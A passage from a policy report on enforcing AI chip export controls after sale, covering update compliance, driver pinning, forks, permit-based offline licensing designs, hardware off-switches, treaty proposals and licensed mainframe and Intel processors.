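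CNN relied on an unnamed local contact and did not establish who sent the command, how many machines it reached or how long the lock held. The contact believed the holders had found people in Russia to try to bypass the lock, and said the holders could sell the machines for parts. No public report has confirmed the outcome.

Even if the lock held, it did so under favourable conditions. The machines reported their positions, their rightful owner wanted them disabled, and the dealer knew which ones were missing. A smuggled AI chip, by contrast, may have passed through several companies that each bought it openly, and its last lawful owner may be involved in the smuggling. In that case, nobody would tell the vendor which chips to lock.

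### What made compliance high

The cases relied on different legal powers, and the share of products they reached is known for only some of them.

| Case | Legal power | Products | Share reached | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Note 7, United States | Recall agreed with the Consumer Product Safety Commission | About 1.9 million | 96% returned; installations not published | About four months |
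| Volkswagen diesels, Germany | KBA recall order, then loss of registration | About 2.4 million | More than 90% | Nearly three years |
| Tesla rolling stop | US vehicle-safety law | 53,822 | Listed as 100% | About a month from first meeting to planned release |
| Tesla driver assistance | US vehicle-safety law | 2,031,220 | 98.8% | 28 months to the recall, then about two years |
| Waymo and school buses | US vehicle-safety law | More than 3,000 | 100% | About a month after the inquiry opened |
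| Wi-Fi routers | FCC conditions for selling radio equipment | Not published | Only routers sold under the new rules | About two years |
| DJI flight limits | None | Not published | Not published | In place for over a decade, then lifted |
| Farm machines from Melitopol | None | Up to 27 | Not known | Within weeks |

Tesla got its high figures without threatening anyone. Its cars have their own internet connection, the company knew which software each one ran, and owners lost little from the updates. Many drivers probably did not notice that they could no longer play sounds through an outside speaker while driving. The owner of an AI chip would notice losing computing power worth thousands of dollars, and would behave more like the Volkswagen owners who expected a weaker engine.

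Volkswagen owners who had refused the update either accepted it or lost the use of their cars, because the state had their names and addresses and could withdraw the registration they needed to drive. Registration is a strong second means of enforcement because it does not depend on the software. Officials could enforce it without access to the car's software, and a driver who had secretly reversed the update would still have been breaking the law. The nearest equivalents for a data centre would be its operating licence, its supply of new chips and its contracts with customers. Governments would have little of this to withhold from a company that bought smuggled chips and kept them in a country that did not cooperate.

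Refunds would be harder to use for AI chips. Samsung could buy back a phone that cost about $850, and its owner could replace it the same day. An AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and when supplies are short, a refund at the original price would not buy another. Governments could pay more than the original price, but smugglers might then buy chips to sell them back at a profit.

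## Observed behaviour: who installs updates, who refuses and who forks

Most drivers in Tesla's recalls had little to gain by refusing the update, which partly explains why nearly all of the cars got it. Researchers have studied updating for more than twenty years, mainly because people who skip security fixes leave their computers open to attack. Their work shows how many people delay updates and for how long, but almost none of it concerns updates that deliberately restrict the owner.

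### People who lost something to an update

In the closest study, *Betrayed by Updates* (2014), Vaniea, Rader and Wash interviewed only 37 Windows users, all non-technical graduate students at Michigan State University, for about an hour each. They asked what the students would do in situations such as a prompt to restart the browser mid-task, and whether anything similar had happened to them.

One woman installed a new version of iTunes, Apple's music program, and found that it could no longer manage her old iPod. She then refused every later iTunes update because she was "mad at them". Several others became wary after a redesign that mostly rearranged the screen. Some had learned to check blogs and forums before updating, and one skipped a version because strangers had complained about it.

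Vaniea and colleagues concluded that people who decline one update often decline later ones for the same program, including security fixes. Skipping a single update can leave many flaws unfixed; an earlier iTunes release, for example, fixed 163 vulnerabilities. The researchers suggested separating security fixes from other changes, though they doubted that users could tell the two apart.

Only one of the stories in the study is about a lost function, so the study can't show how common her reaction is. What people say about their updates is also unreliable. *Out of the Loop* (Wash, Rader and colleagues, 2014) compared what 37 Windows 7 users believed and wanted with logs from their computers. Of the 37 users, 28 misunderstood what their computer was doing, and more than half could not carry out their intentions, so some people who think they are refusing updates are probably receiving them.

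### Administrators who wait

In companies, system administrators usually decide whether to install updates. *Not as easy as just update* (2024) surveyed 220 administrators in August and September 2021. In four cases out of five, they or their team had the final say. About half tested updates by installing them on a few machines first and then on the rest in stages. Just over a third had a separate test environment, and 12% did no testing. Installation was mostly automatic for 60% and fully automatic for only 16%.

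Administrators who can't test updates themselves can wait for other people to find the faults. *To Patch, or not To Patch?* (2023) describes a forum where users posted their results along with the exact update and system they had. Such users would probably soon discover a restriction that a vendor added to a driver without announcing it.

*Not as easy as just update* cites research on 774 computers at one company, where updates took from ten minutes to several years to arrive. *Why, How and Where of Delays in Software Security Patch Management* (2022) traced 132 delayed tasks at two healthcare organisations between 2016 and 2021. The causes included the need to keep services running, since many updates require a restart.

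Bondar and Assal (2026), in *Security issues should be addressed immediately regardless of who created it*, interviewed seven administrators in North America and surveyed 124 more about how they decide whether to fix a vulnerability. The interviewees weighed the benefits of a fix against its drawbacks, but the drawbacks hardly mattered if the flaw could do serious damage. By that reasoning, they would decline an update that only restricted a chip unless the vendor bundled it with something useful or refusing it carried a legal penalty.

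All of these surveys rely on what administrators say about themselves, and the 220 came largely from online communities where people discuss patching, so they may be more careful than average. The administrators surveyed also wanted their updates to work. An administrator who holds back a patch for two weeks normally expects to install it, but a cloud company that stood to lose half its computing power from an update would not plan to install it, and could pay engineers and lawyers to help it keep refusing.

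### How fast new versions spread

Apple publishes the most regular figures, which count the iPhones that use its App Store on a particular day. *Are people updating to iOS 26?* (9to5Mac, 2026) and *iOS 26 adoption grows, but still lags slightly behind iOS 18* (Mendes, 2026) reported the results for February and June 2026. The Android figure comes from Google, which releases such numbers irregularly, according to *New numbers on version distribution* (heise online). *Android 16 is off to a strong start* (Android Authority, 2026) dates it to early December 2025. For servers and cryptocurrency software, *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026) reviews earlier measurements.

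| Software | Time since release or warning | Share updated | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS 26, iPhones up to four years old | 150 days | 74% | 9to5Mac |
| iOS 26, iPhones up to four years old | Nearly nine months | 86% | Mendes |
| iOS 26, all iPhones that can run it | Nearly nine months | 79% | Mendes |
| Android 16, all Android devices | Nearly six months | 7.5% | Android Authority |
| Servers with the OpenSSL encryption flaws of 2002 | Two weeks | Under a third | *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* |
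| Parity, a program for running Ethereum | One month | About 60% | *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* |

The table exaggerates the gap between iPhones and Android phones, because Google's figure includes old devices that cannot run Android 16, but much of the gap is real. Apple sends each version directly to its own phones, whereas most Android owners have to wait for the phone's manufacturer to adapt Google's release. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* cites research that found the vendor's speed mattered more than the users', and that automatic updates had the largest effect on how quickly programs were patched. After the Heartbleed flaw of 2014, telling operators directly that their servers were vulnerable raised the rate of patching by about half.

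Later versions seem to follow a similar pattern. *iOS 27 přebírá vedení. Na většině iPhonů už vystřídal předchozí generaci* (Vaculík, 2026) put iOS 27 at 60.7% of iPhones in early December 2026, but that figure comes from a Czech technology site's own tracking and isn't comparable with Apple's count. Apple's method would also miss a phone that its owner kept off the App Store. Similarly, a vendor that counted AI chips by their connections to its servers would miss any chip that didn't connect.

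The closest measurement to AI computing is of Ollama, a program for running language models on personal computers or rented servers. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports daily scans of the public internet for a year from February 2025, which found 152,137 addresses with a publicly accessible Ollama server. For each of five security flaws, only 0.43% to 2.90% of the addresses running a vulnerable version upgraded while they remained visible. The versions in use became newer mainly because old addresses disappeared and new ones appeared with newer software.

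Those percentages probably understate how many operators upgraded. About a quarter of the addresses appeared on only one day, and an operator who installed a new version and came back under another address would count as one departure and one arrival rather than an upgrade. People who leave such a server open to the internet are unlikely to be the most careful operators. Xu and colleagues warn against applying their results even to similar programs. The pattern still matters for chips, because a restriction can become common through new purchases even if hardly any existing machines are updated.

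### Pinned drivers in AI data centres

There seem to be no public figures on which driver versions AI data centres run, but operators have well-known practical reasons to stay on one version. An AI program depends on several layers that must work together: the chip's firmware, the driver, CUDA (Nvidia's software for running general calculations on its GPUs) and a programming framework such as PyTorch. Changing a server's driver means stopping its work. A training run may use thousands of GPUs, so a fault on one server can interrupt all of them, and faults are harder to trace if the servers run different versions. Operators therefore test one combination and keep it for months, until a planned maintenance period.

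Nvidia caters for this. NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* describes long-term support branches, which receive fixes for three years, and production branches, which receive them for one. Both get quarterly releases with bug fixes and security updates, though Nvidia promises only "reasonable effort" for the long-term ones. It also publishes new feature branches for customers who want to try the latest functions. NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions* lists four branches:

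| Driver branch | Type | End of support | Newest CUDA generation without an add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| R535 | Long-term support | June 2026 | 12 |
| R580 | Long-term support | June 2028 | 13 |
| R595 | Production | March 2027 | 13 |
| R610 | New feature | August 2026 | 13 |

An operator can stay on R580 and still install its quarterly releases. If Nvidia put a restriction only in later branches, that operator could avoid it until June 2028 without giving up security fixes. If Nvidia also put the restriction in R580's quarterly releases, refusing it would mean missing fixes from the start. An operator who froze the first version of a long-term branch would miss about twelve releases over the branch's life. The pressure on owners to accept a restriction therefore depends on which branches the vendor puts it in, and a regulator would have to specify which branches its rule covered.

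Missing fixes matters more to some operators than to others. A driver flaw can let one program interfere with others on the same machine, which is a serious problem for a cloud company that rents its servers to strangers but less of one for a laboratory that runs only its own programs on a closed network.

Compatibility declines more slowly. R535 supports CUDA 12, and an operator who needs CUDA 13 must install either a newer driver or an add-on package from Nvidia. Over time, framework developers stop supporting old CUDA versions, and new models depend on recent framework features. An old driver also doesn't recognise chips released after it, so the operator can't add them to the same pinned system. But models that ran when the driver was frozen continue to run at the same speed.

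Hardware also keeps working after support ends. Nvidia now supplies only security updates for several older generations of gaming card and will stop those in October 2028, according to BGR's *Why Nvidia Discontinued Support For Some Of The Most Popular Graphics Cards*. A system with frozen software would become a handicap within a year or two for an operator who wants to train a new kind of model every year, but someone who mainly wants to run existing models could keep it for most of the chip's life.

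### Forks and where they stop

If a program's licence allows it, users can fork the program, which means copying it and continuing to develop it themselves, instead of staying on an old version. In August 2023 HashiCorp changed the licence of Terraform, a widely used tool for setting up cloud servers, to stop competitors from building on new versions. Opponents of the change took the last version under the old licence and released a stable fork, OpenTofu, in January 2024. When the database company Redis tightened its licence in March 2024, the Linux Foundation announced a fork called Valkey eight days later, with support from Amazon, Google and Oracle.

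These are among the few public cases in which large, well-funded companies refused a vendor's new terms outright. The companies moved much faster than the administrators in the surveys, but they also had everything they needed, since the source code was public, the old licence allowed copying, and the programs ran on ordinary servers that accept any software.

Replacing the software is harder on phones. Volunteers maintain LineageOS and GrapheneOS, alternative systems based on Android's open-source code, and people use them to keep an old phone going or to get away from Google's services. An owner can normally install one only if the manufacturer lets the phone start software that the manufacturer hasn't signed, and many don't. Makers of third-party router firmware face the same obstacle. Even on a phone that allows it, the modem and some other components run closed firmware, which the volunteers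 can't fix once the manufacturer stops doing so.

The clearest example of this limit is Nouveau, an open-source Linux driver for Nvidia's graphics cards. Its developers had little help from Nvidia and wrote it by studying how the cards behaved. According to Red Hat's slides for the Linux Plumbers Conference, Nvidia began requiring signed firmware in 2014 with its second generation of Maxwell chips. It supplied some signed firmware for Nouveau, but not the part that changes the chip's clock speed. These cards start at a low speed, so they stayed slow with Nouveau. The developers couldn't fix this by changing the driver, because the chip would reject any replacement firmware they wrote.

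Nvidia sold the cards with the signature check already in place, so this was not a post-sale revocation. But for years, a capable and persistent group of programmers could do very little about a function that depended on the vendor's key.

The situation improved when Nvidia added a processor to its newer GPUs, moved much of the driver's work into firmware that runs there, and let Linux distributors include that firmware. *A Nouveau graphics driver update* (Corbet, 2023) reports a talk by Dave Airlie, who maintains Linux's graphics code. With Nvidia's firmware, Nouveau could run recent cards at full speed. The part of the driver that outsiders can write had also improved. A new compiler, which translates graphics programs into instructions for the chip, raised one test from 20 frames per second to over 1,000. But Nouveau could not yet run general calculations such as AI programs.

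Nouveau now depends more on Nvidia. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports that Nvidia's GSP firmware is optional on RTX 20 and RTX 30 cards, although they need it to run fast, and required from the RTX 40 series on. Nvidia doesn't document much of the firmware's interface and changes it between versions. Phoronix's *Nouveau NVIDIA GSP Firmware Support Merged For Linux 6.7* quotes the developers' plan to pin the driver to one firmware release "for as long as possible".

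In May 2022 Nvidia also published the source code of the part of its driver that runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. According to the Red Hat slides, it had first moved the "secrets" into the firmware. Outsiders can therefore fork that part of the driver, and an operator with good engineers could soon remove a restriction that existed only there. Forking the driver would not remove a restriction in the signed firmware, but the operator could keep an older firmware version without the restriction unless rollback protection already prevented this.

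### Staying offline, buying older stock and changing supplier

Some organisations have long run machines without regular updates. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) covers the computers that control factories and other industrial equipment, whose operators often can't install fixes on a normal schedule. Instead, the operators separate these systems from other networks, monitor them closely, and filter out traffic that would exploit a known flaw. An AI training cluster could operate much the same way, since it doesn't need to accept connections from the public. The US Air Force laboratory that kept its PlayStation 3s on old firmware was in a similar position.

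Zcash, a cryptocurrency, deals with slow updaters by making old releases of its software expire when the network changes its rules, as *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* notes. This works because the software is useless outside the network. Owners of AI chips, however, could avoid chips with expiry dates.

Buyers could avoid a restriction by buying hardware made before it. American farmers have bid up the prices of tractors from the 1970s and 1980s, partly because they can repair them without the manufacturer's software. This would work less well for AI chips, because the supply of older chips is fixed, most already have owners who are using them, and newer generations do more work for the same electricity. A buyer who needed a few thousand chips might get them by paying more, but a company that planned to keep up with the largest developers could not rely on older chips.

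Changing supplier takes longest, because years of AI software was written for Nvidia's CUDA. It is easiest for companies such as Google and Amazon, which design their own chips, and for buyers whose government pays for an alternative, as in China's shift to domestic chips. After a buyer switches, the vendor can no longer send it updates, and a government that relied on the vendor's records would have no record of the buyer's new hardware.

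## Published designs: AI chips that need a permit to run

An owner can usually avoid an update that removes a capability by staying offline or keeping an old driver. Staying offline does not help under offline licensing, because the chip stops working when its permit runs out.

Two American research institutes described chips that need a permit to run in January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), called the permits "operating licenses" and compared them to the product licences that unlock commercial software. RAND's report called the scheme offline licensing. BIS had invited proposals of this kind in October 2023, suggesting it might exempt chips from some export rules if their hardware could limit the training of large AI models.

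Both reports surveyed several mechanisms but left out most of the engineering. Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version of a permit scheme that a chip company could deliver as a firmware update, in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. The paper is still the most detailed public account of how such a scheme could be added to chips that customers already own.

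### The permit and the checks

A permit is a small file that contains a device ID number, the permit's own serial number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. A clock cycle is a processor's basic unit of time. The regulator signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The owner can't substitute another key because the chip starts only firmware that its maker has signed.

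The chip then works through the following steps:

1. After secure boot, it looks in its memory for an unused permit.
2. It checks that the device number is its own, that the serial number is higher than that of any permit it has used, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no permit passes, it reports an error and refuses to compute until the owner supplies one that does.
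4. If a permit passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to a meter and runs normally.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and looks for another permit.

An owner can load several permits in advance so that the chip runs without a pause between them. The chips don't need an internet connection. The operator of an isolated data centre could send the regulator a list of device numbers, by email if necessary, and carry the permits in as files. Petrie wants the regulator to approve permits and the chip company only to distribute them, because a company that had to refuse its own customers would have a conflict of interest.

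The meter counts cycles because every AI chip can count them and they roughly track running time, which is easy to write rules about. Unlike Nvidia's mining limit, the count does not depend on what the chip is doing, so a weather forecast uses up a permit just as a language model does. O'Gara and colleagues write that a chip could also meter other things, including arithmetic operations, energy and the volume of data it moves to memory. They also describe milder penalties than a halt, such as slowing only the memory. In RAND's version, a chip with an expired permit falls back to 1% of its normal performance.

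### How long a permit lasts

The example permit in Petrie's paper allows 10^15 clock cycles. The paper gives no clock speed, so assume 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, a plausible figure for a data-centre GPU:

10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

The same sum for other sizes of permit, with a chip that runs without a break, gives these figures:

| Cycles allowed | How long the permit lasts | Permits per chip in five years |
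|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 16 hours | About 2,700 |
| 10^15 | 6.8 days | About 270 |
| 10^16 | 68 days | 27 |
| 10^17 | 1.9 years | 3 |

The middle column also shows the longest a chip can keep running after the regulator stops issuing permits, if the owner has no spare permits. In a large fleet the chips would renew at different times, so half of them would stop within half that period. A regulator could halt a three-month training run partway through if permits lasted a week, but not if they lasted 10^17 cycles, because the run would end long before any chip needed a new one.

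Small permits make owners more dependent on the issuer's systems. A million chips on week-long permits would need nearly 150,000 new ones a day. Computers can easily sign that many, but a week-long outage would stop every chip whose owner had no spare permits. Spares protect against an outage, but they delay revocation by as long as they last. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its earlier permits before issuing more.

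Two hardware limits are reasons to make permits larger. First, a chip loses whatever is left of its permit when it powers off, because saving the remainder securely would take rewritable memory that the owner can't alter. An operator who restarts machines every month would therefore use at least 60 permits per chip in five years, whatever their size. Second, the chip has to remember which permits it has used. Petrie proposes recording this in one-way fuses, like those that record the firmware version, but thinks a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. At one fuse per permit, a chip with 100 spare fuses would need permits of at least about 18 days each to run for five years.

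A chip without suitable memory could instead request authorisation every time it starts. Each request would contain random data, so an old reply would not work for a new one. The owner would have to exchange messages with the regulator after every restart and could not load a stock of files in advance.

### Whether this is a kill switch

Supporters of offline licensing disagree about whether to call it a remote off-switch. CNAS's working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (December 2024) states that the scheme "does not imply an at-will remote shutdown capability" and does not advocate one. It adds that issuing a permit could require the agreement of several governments and companies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie and three co-authors, describes a permit that a chip needs for all its work as "effectively a remote off-switch".

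How long a permit lasts determines how quickly a regulator can shut down a data centre by refusing to renew permits. Permits that last 16 hours allow a shutdown within a day, while permits that last 68 days give the owner time to appeal, go to court or move the work elsewhere. In both cases, someone other than the owner can stop the chip from running. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests another arrangement, in which an outside inspector could see permit requests but not refuse them.

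### What the regulator has to know

A regulator can use permits to stop a smuggled chip only after learning that something is wrong. CNAS's working paper recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. With week-long permits, the shell company would have had to apply for 2,400 permits every week. Petrie points out that a smuggler would have to file false applications, and that a regulator who found chips missing at a random inspection could stop issuing permits for them.

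This improves on the present rules, under which a seller checks the buyer once. But a permit is a file that can be forwarded to wherever the chips are, and a regulator who still believed they were in Malaysia would keep issuing permits. CNAS therefore pairs offline licensing with location checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise suggests making renewal depend on the chip reporting its location, its activity or its compliance with other limits.

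### What the chip must already have

Petrie ranks the security features that the scheme relies on. He found public evidence of them for one AI chip, Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's product brief for one version, the H100 NVL, lists "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". Later reviews add some detail. One of them, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), draws on RAND's account of the chip.

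| Feature | Why the scheme needs it | Importance | Public evidence for the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and rollback protection | Stops the chip from running firmware without the permit check | High | Listed in Nvidia's product brief |
| Protected memory | Records used permits and the device number | High, unless the chip requests a permit at each start | Implied by rollback protection; spare space unknown |
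| Attestation | Shows the regulator that the update is installed and permits are in use | Medium | Present, according to Ansari; Petrie was unsure whether it covers the rollback counter |
| Several meters that check one another | Makes tampering with one meter harder | Medium | Counters for operations, data traffic and power, according to Ansari |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | Reveals or defeats physical attacks | Medium | None reported |

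These features protect cloud customers from malicious software and from each other. In its published descriptions, Nvidia does not promise that they will withstand attacks by a chip's owner with physical access to it. According to CNAS's working paper, the firmware checks in Nvidia's latest data-centre chips are "likely not robust" against people with physical access, and the H100's protections for data in use cannot keep out a foreign adversary who holds smuggled chips.

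### Development time and known weaknesses

Petrie estimated that a chip company could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. In the best case, the firmware could be on new and existing chips within a year, and a hardware version could follow in two to four years. Petrie called the development estimate rough because the relevant details of AI chips are not public. The estimate covers only the time to write the firmware, not the time to persuade owners to install it or set up an agency to issue the permits.

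The paper lists several weaknesses, including altered or outdated firmware, reuse of permits, interference with the meter or the halt, stockpiling, and theft of the regulator's or the chip maker's signing keys. Signed firmware and protected memory deal with the first two. Requiring several regulators to sign each permit would reduce the risk from a stolen key. Defences against interference with the meter or the halt depend on how the chip is built, so the paper can only sketch them.

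If the maker signs a single faulty release, as Nvidia did with its developer driver in March 2021, any chip whose rollback counter still permits that release can keep using it. Petrie proposes thorough testing before each release, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and review by people with no ties to the chip makers, because the makers may care more about keeping costs low and avoiding disruption to customers.

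The paper concludes that a firmware-only scheme "is not fully secure" but might make workarounds unreliable or very expensive. Petrie argues that a successful attack on one chip in a laboratory would not defeat the scheme. A physical attack takes equipment and skill, and someone who wanted to train a large model would have to repeat it on thousands of chips without breaking many of them.

Whether an attack is too expensive depends on what the chip is worth. If a chip costs $30,000 and attacking it costs $2,000, the attack adds about 7% to the price, and a buyer who can't get chips legally would probably pay it. An attack that destroyed a third of the chips would raise the cost of each working one by half, before counting the attacker's labour. That might deter a commercial smuggler, but a government might still accept it. Nobody has published measured attack costs for a permit scheme on an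 AI chip, so the claim that workarounds would be too expensive is untested.

By contrast, an attacker who found a software flaw could use it on every chip of the same type with almost no extra effort. The scheme would have to defend well against both kinds of attack, and a firmware update can repair only software flaws.

### Chips that customers already have

Petrie's design can reach chips already sold because it needs no new hardware, but only if their owners install the update.

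The paper offers three ways to get the update installed. A government could order owners to install it. If it couldn't, BIS could make the update a condition for keeping a "presumption of approval", the status under which it expects to grant a buyer's export licence. The chip company could also withhold its warranty. Owners would prove compliance through attestation, ideally with evidence that the counter had gone up.

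Each of these works on an owner with something to lose, such as a cloud company that buys new chips every year. A company running smuggled chips has no warranty or approval status to lose, and it is outside the order's reach.

The more limited proposal in CNAS's January 2024 report was an early firmware version for planned exports to places with a high risk of diversion, with the permits tied to the terms of the export licence. The maker could install the check and raise the counter before shipment, so the buyer would have no old firmware to keep. This would not cover chips sold earlier, but it would spare the maker from having to persuade their owners to update.

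Chip companies might cooperate for commercial reasons. Petrie suggests the scheme could let them sell to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude, and CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department promise market access in return for specified security features. Market access gives companies a reason to add the check to new chips, but it gives owners of existing chips without the check no reason to accept it.

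### Building the check into the hardware

Unlike firmware licensing, the design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) can't be added to older chips, but it offers much stronger protection. Firmware licensing depends on a few components, which a sophisticated attacker can focus on. The newer design puts thousands of small "security blocks" throughout the chip. Each controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition in one area or routing data left or right.

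Every block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a random number and sends it out, the regulator returns a signed permit for that number, and the block raises its allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation, and once it reaches zero, computations that pass through the block fail or give wrong results. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on each chip without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

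Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The regulator's public key would be part of the circuit, and the chip would hold no secret to extract. Petrie also proposes mixing several types of block that rely on different mathematics, so that a breakthrough against one would leave the others working.

The paper defines success as stopping a covert, well-funded project, for example one with a budget of $1 billion, from using 10,000 or more chips without authorisation. Resisting a state that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal. States may also take part in designing or making the chips, and could plant a weakness in them. Petrie recommends auditing the final design and taking apart a sample of finished chips to guard against this.

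Legitimate owners would face new risks. A fault in the blocks could stop one of their chips. If someone destroyed every copy of the regulator's signing keys, all the chips would stop for good, so Petrie calls for backups in several places. Permits would have to last for days to leave time to repair a broken connection. Renewal would send about 10 kilobytes out of each chip, which may worry operators who keep their data centres isolated to prevent leaks.

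Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors would be tight for a block with the same protections as smart cards and payment terminals, which use a good deal of circuitry to hide secrets and resist interference. This looks manageable, since blocks five times as large would take up only 2.5% of an H100's transistors. The extra testing, design work and power consumption would be harder to accommodate, and the paper doesn't estimate them.

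The third design, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, places an extra processor beside the AI chip inside a sealed enclosure. The extra processor monitors the instructions and data that pass in and out, and it can wipe its secrets or blow fuses if someone opens the enclosure. Designers can focus on protecting a single enclosure, but an attacker who gets through it defeats the whole mechanism. According to Ansari, nobody has published an estimate of how much the checking would slow the chip.

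That extra processor could enforce more specific rules than an on-off permit can. Most of the rules would be the same for every owner, such as a cap on the size of a training run. A developer might need a permit only to exceed the cap, and would have to pass an audit to get one. The authority could withdraw the permit by declining to renew it. Owners who stayed under the cap would never deal with the regulator. But the chip would need to measure training reliably, a problem that Petrie's first design avoided by counting cycles.

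Hardware is also harder to fix than firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that makers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after manufacture, and that flawed security features could mean replacing millions of chips. According to the paper, the security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to be robust, partly because leading outside experts don't test most designs.

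### How ready the designs are

By April 2026 neither of the two hardware designs had reached the stage of a manufactured chip that someone could attack, according to Ansari. Ansari sorted 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI hardware into four levels of readiness: deployable now, near-term, in need of research and development, and speculative. The third level means that a mechanism is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The entries closest to permits and off-switches came out as follows:

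| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Export controls; cloud companies refusing customers | Deployable now |
| Software checks on a chip's location | Near-term |
| Permit systems that use existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Permit systems that resist a state with the chip in its hands | Needs research and development |
| Hardware off-switches; licensing enforced by hardware | Needs research and development |
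| Remote disabling of chips | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
| Training runs that several governments must approve cryptographically | Speculative |

The table has no separate row for firmware licensing as Petrie described it in 2024. It falls somewhere between the third and fourth rows, depending on whom it has to stop. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, using the more cautious view wherever sources disagreed, and secret or company research might be further along. Even so, the ratings are consistent with what happened to Petrie's 2024 timetable, in which permit firmware could, at best, have been on chips during 2025.

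Longview Philanthropy offered $2 million to $10 million in total, through its *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break them. Ten million dollars would buy a few hundred AI chips. Outside researchers can test ideas, but they cannot build a permit check into a product without the chip companies' engineers.

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip companies could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. The full report, as Ansari cites it, allows another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Ansari fears that this will take too long. The paper estimates that by some point between about 2032 and 2036, more countries may be making advanced chips and developers may be able to train large models on scattered hardware, which would leave governments with less power to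 insist on the feature.

The four-year estimate for deployment may be too pessimistic. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chips from before the change would provide 40% of the total after one year and 16% after two. However, those older chips, equivalent to tens of millions of H100s, would still work without permits.

Ansari advises governments to fund the research but not to pass laws that assume the mechanisms already exist. The paper argues that governments don't need tamper-proof chips. For companies and well-resourced non-state groups, evading the check only has to cost more than complying. For states, tampering only has to leave traces that an inspector would find, which is how the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear material. That standard is easier to meet, but it works only where inspectors can get to the chips.

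### Permits in proposed treaties

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI and recorded which enforcement measures each contained. Three include firmware-based offline licensing and four include a kill switch. One has both, so six contain at least one. Seven include on-site inspectors.

The three mentions of firmware licensing are not independent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) took its list of mechanisms mainly from another of the eight, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building more powerful AI. Koopmanschap helped write one of the proposals being compared. The three mentions show that the idea has spread among a small group of authors who favour strict limits, but they do not measure support among governments.

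Permits could serve a different purpose in a treaty than in Petrie's first paper. Koopmanschap and Barten adopt an arrangement from one of the eight proposals, in which AI chips sit in monitored buildings. They see firmware licensing there as a way to reduce inspectors' workload and let permitted work continue, which might make an agreement more acceptable. If the monitoring left doubts, the operator could cut the power to the whole building. If the permit scheme failed, inspectors could still see the chips, so the failure would be an inconvenience. For undeclared chips, the permit would be the only control, and it would work only if the requirement was built into the chip or installed by an update before the chip disappeared.

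## Tests and deployed systems: licensed processors and chips that report their location

No AI chip on the market is known to need a regulator's permit to run. But data-centre customers have long bought machines whose processing power depends on a licence from the maker, and Nvidia now offers software that reports on AI chips in use. Together, these products already contain most of the parts Petrie's permit scheme would need.

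### Processors that need a licence

IBM usually ships its mainframes, the large computers that banks and airlines use to process transactions, with more processor cores than the customer has paid for. A licence record for each machine determines how many cores are active and, on some models, how fast they run. A customer that needs more power buys a new record, and spare cores start working without an engineer opening the cabinet. IBM also sells temporary capacity. A retailer can switch on extra cores before Christmas and pay by the day, and a bank can buy the right to activate spare cores at a second site for up to 90 days after a disaster. Recent models store the records for temporary capacity in advance, so the bank doesn't have to contact IBM during an emergency.

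Offline licensing would also let owners load permits ahead of time. But when a mainframe customer's temporary record runs out, the customer goes back to the capacity it bought outright, whereas an AI chip without a permit would stop.

Intel twice tried charging customers to unlock features on ordinary processors, and gave up both times. In 2010 it sold a $50 upgrade that added cache memory and hyper-threading to a cheap desktop processor, and it ended the programme the following year. In late 2022 it introduced Intel On Demand for server processors, some of which left the factory with their accelerators (circuits that speed up particular jobs, such as encryption and compression) switched off. A customer who paid received a signed file for one specific processor, which kept the file in protected memory and turned the feature on after a restart. The processor could also produce a signed record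 of its licences and how much the customer had used them.

By the end of 2025 Intel had archived the public code for On Demand, and the trade press assumed the scheme had ended. There are no public figures on how many customers paid. Intel's main rival, AMD, sold server processors without paid unlocks, which probably made On Demand hard to sell. On Demand had a signed permit, a meter and a form of attestation, so a large chip company can ship a product with these features. It is weak evidence that such a lock can resist attack, since few people had much to gain from unlocking a compression circuit.

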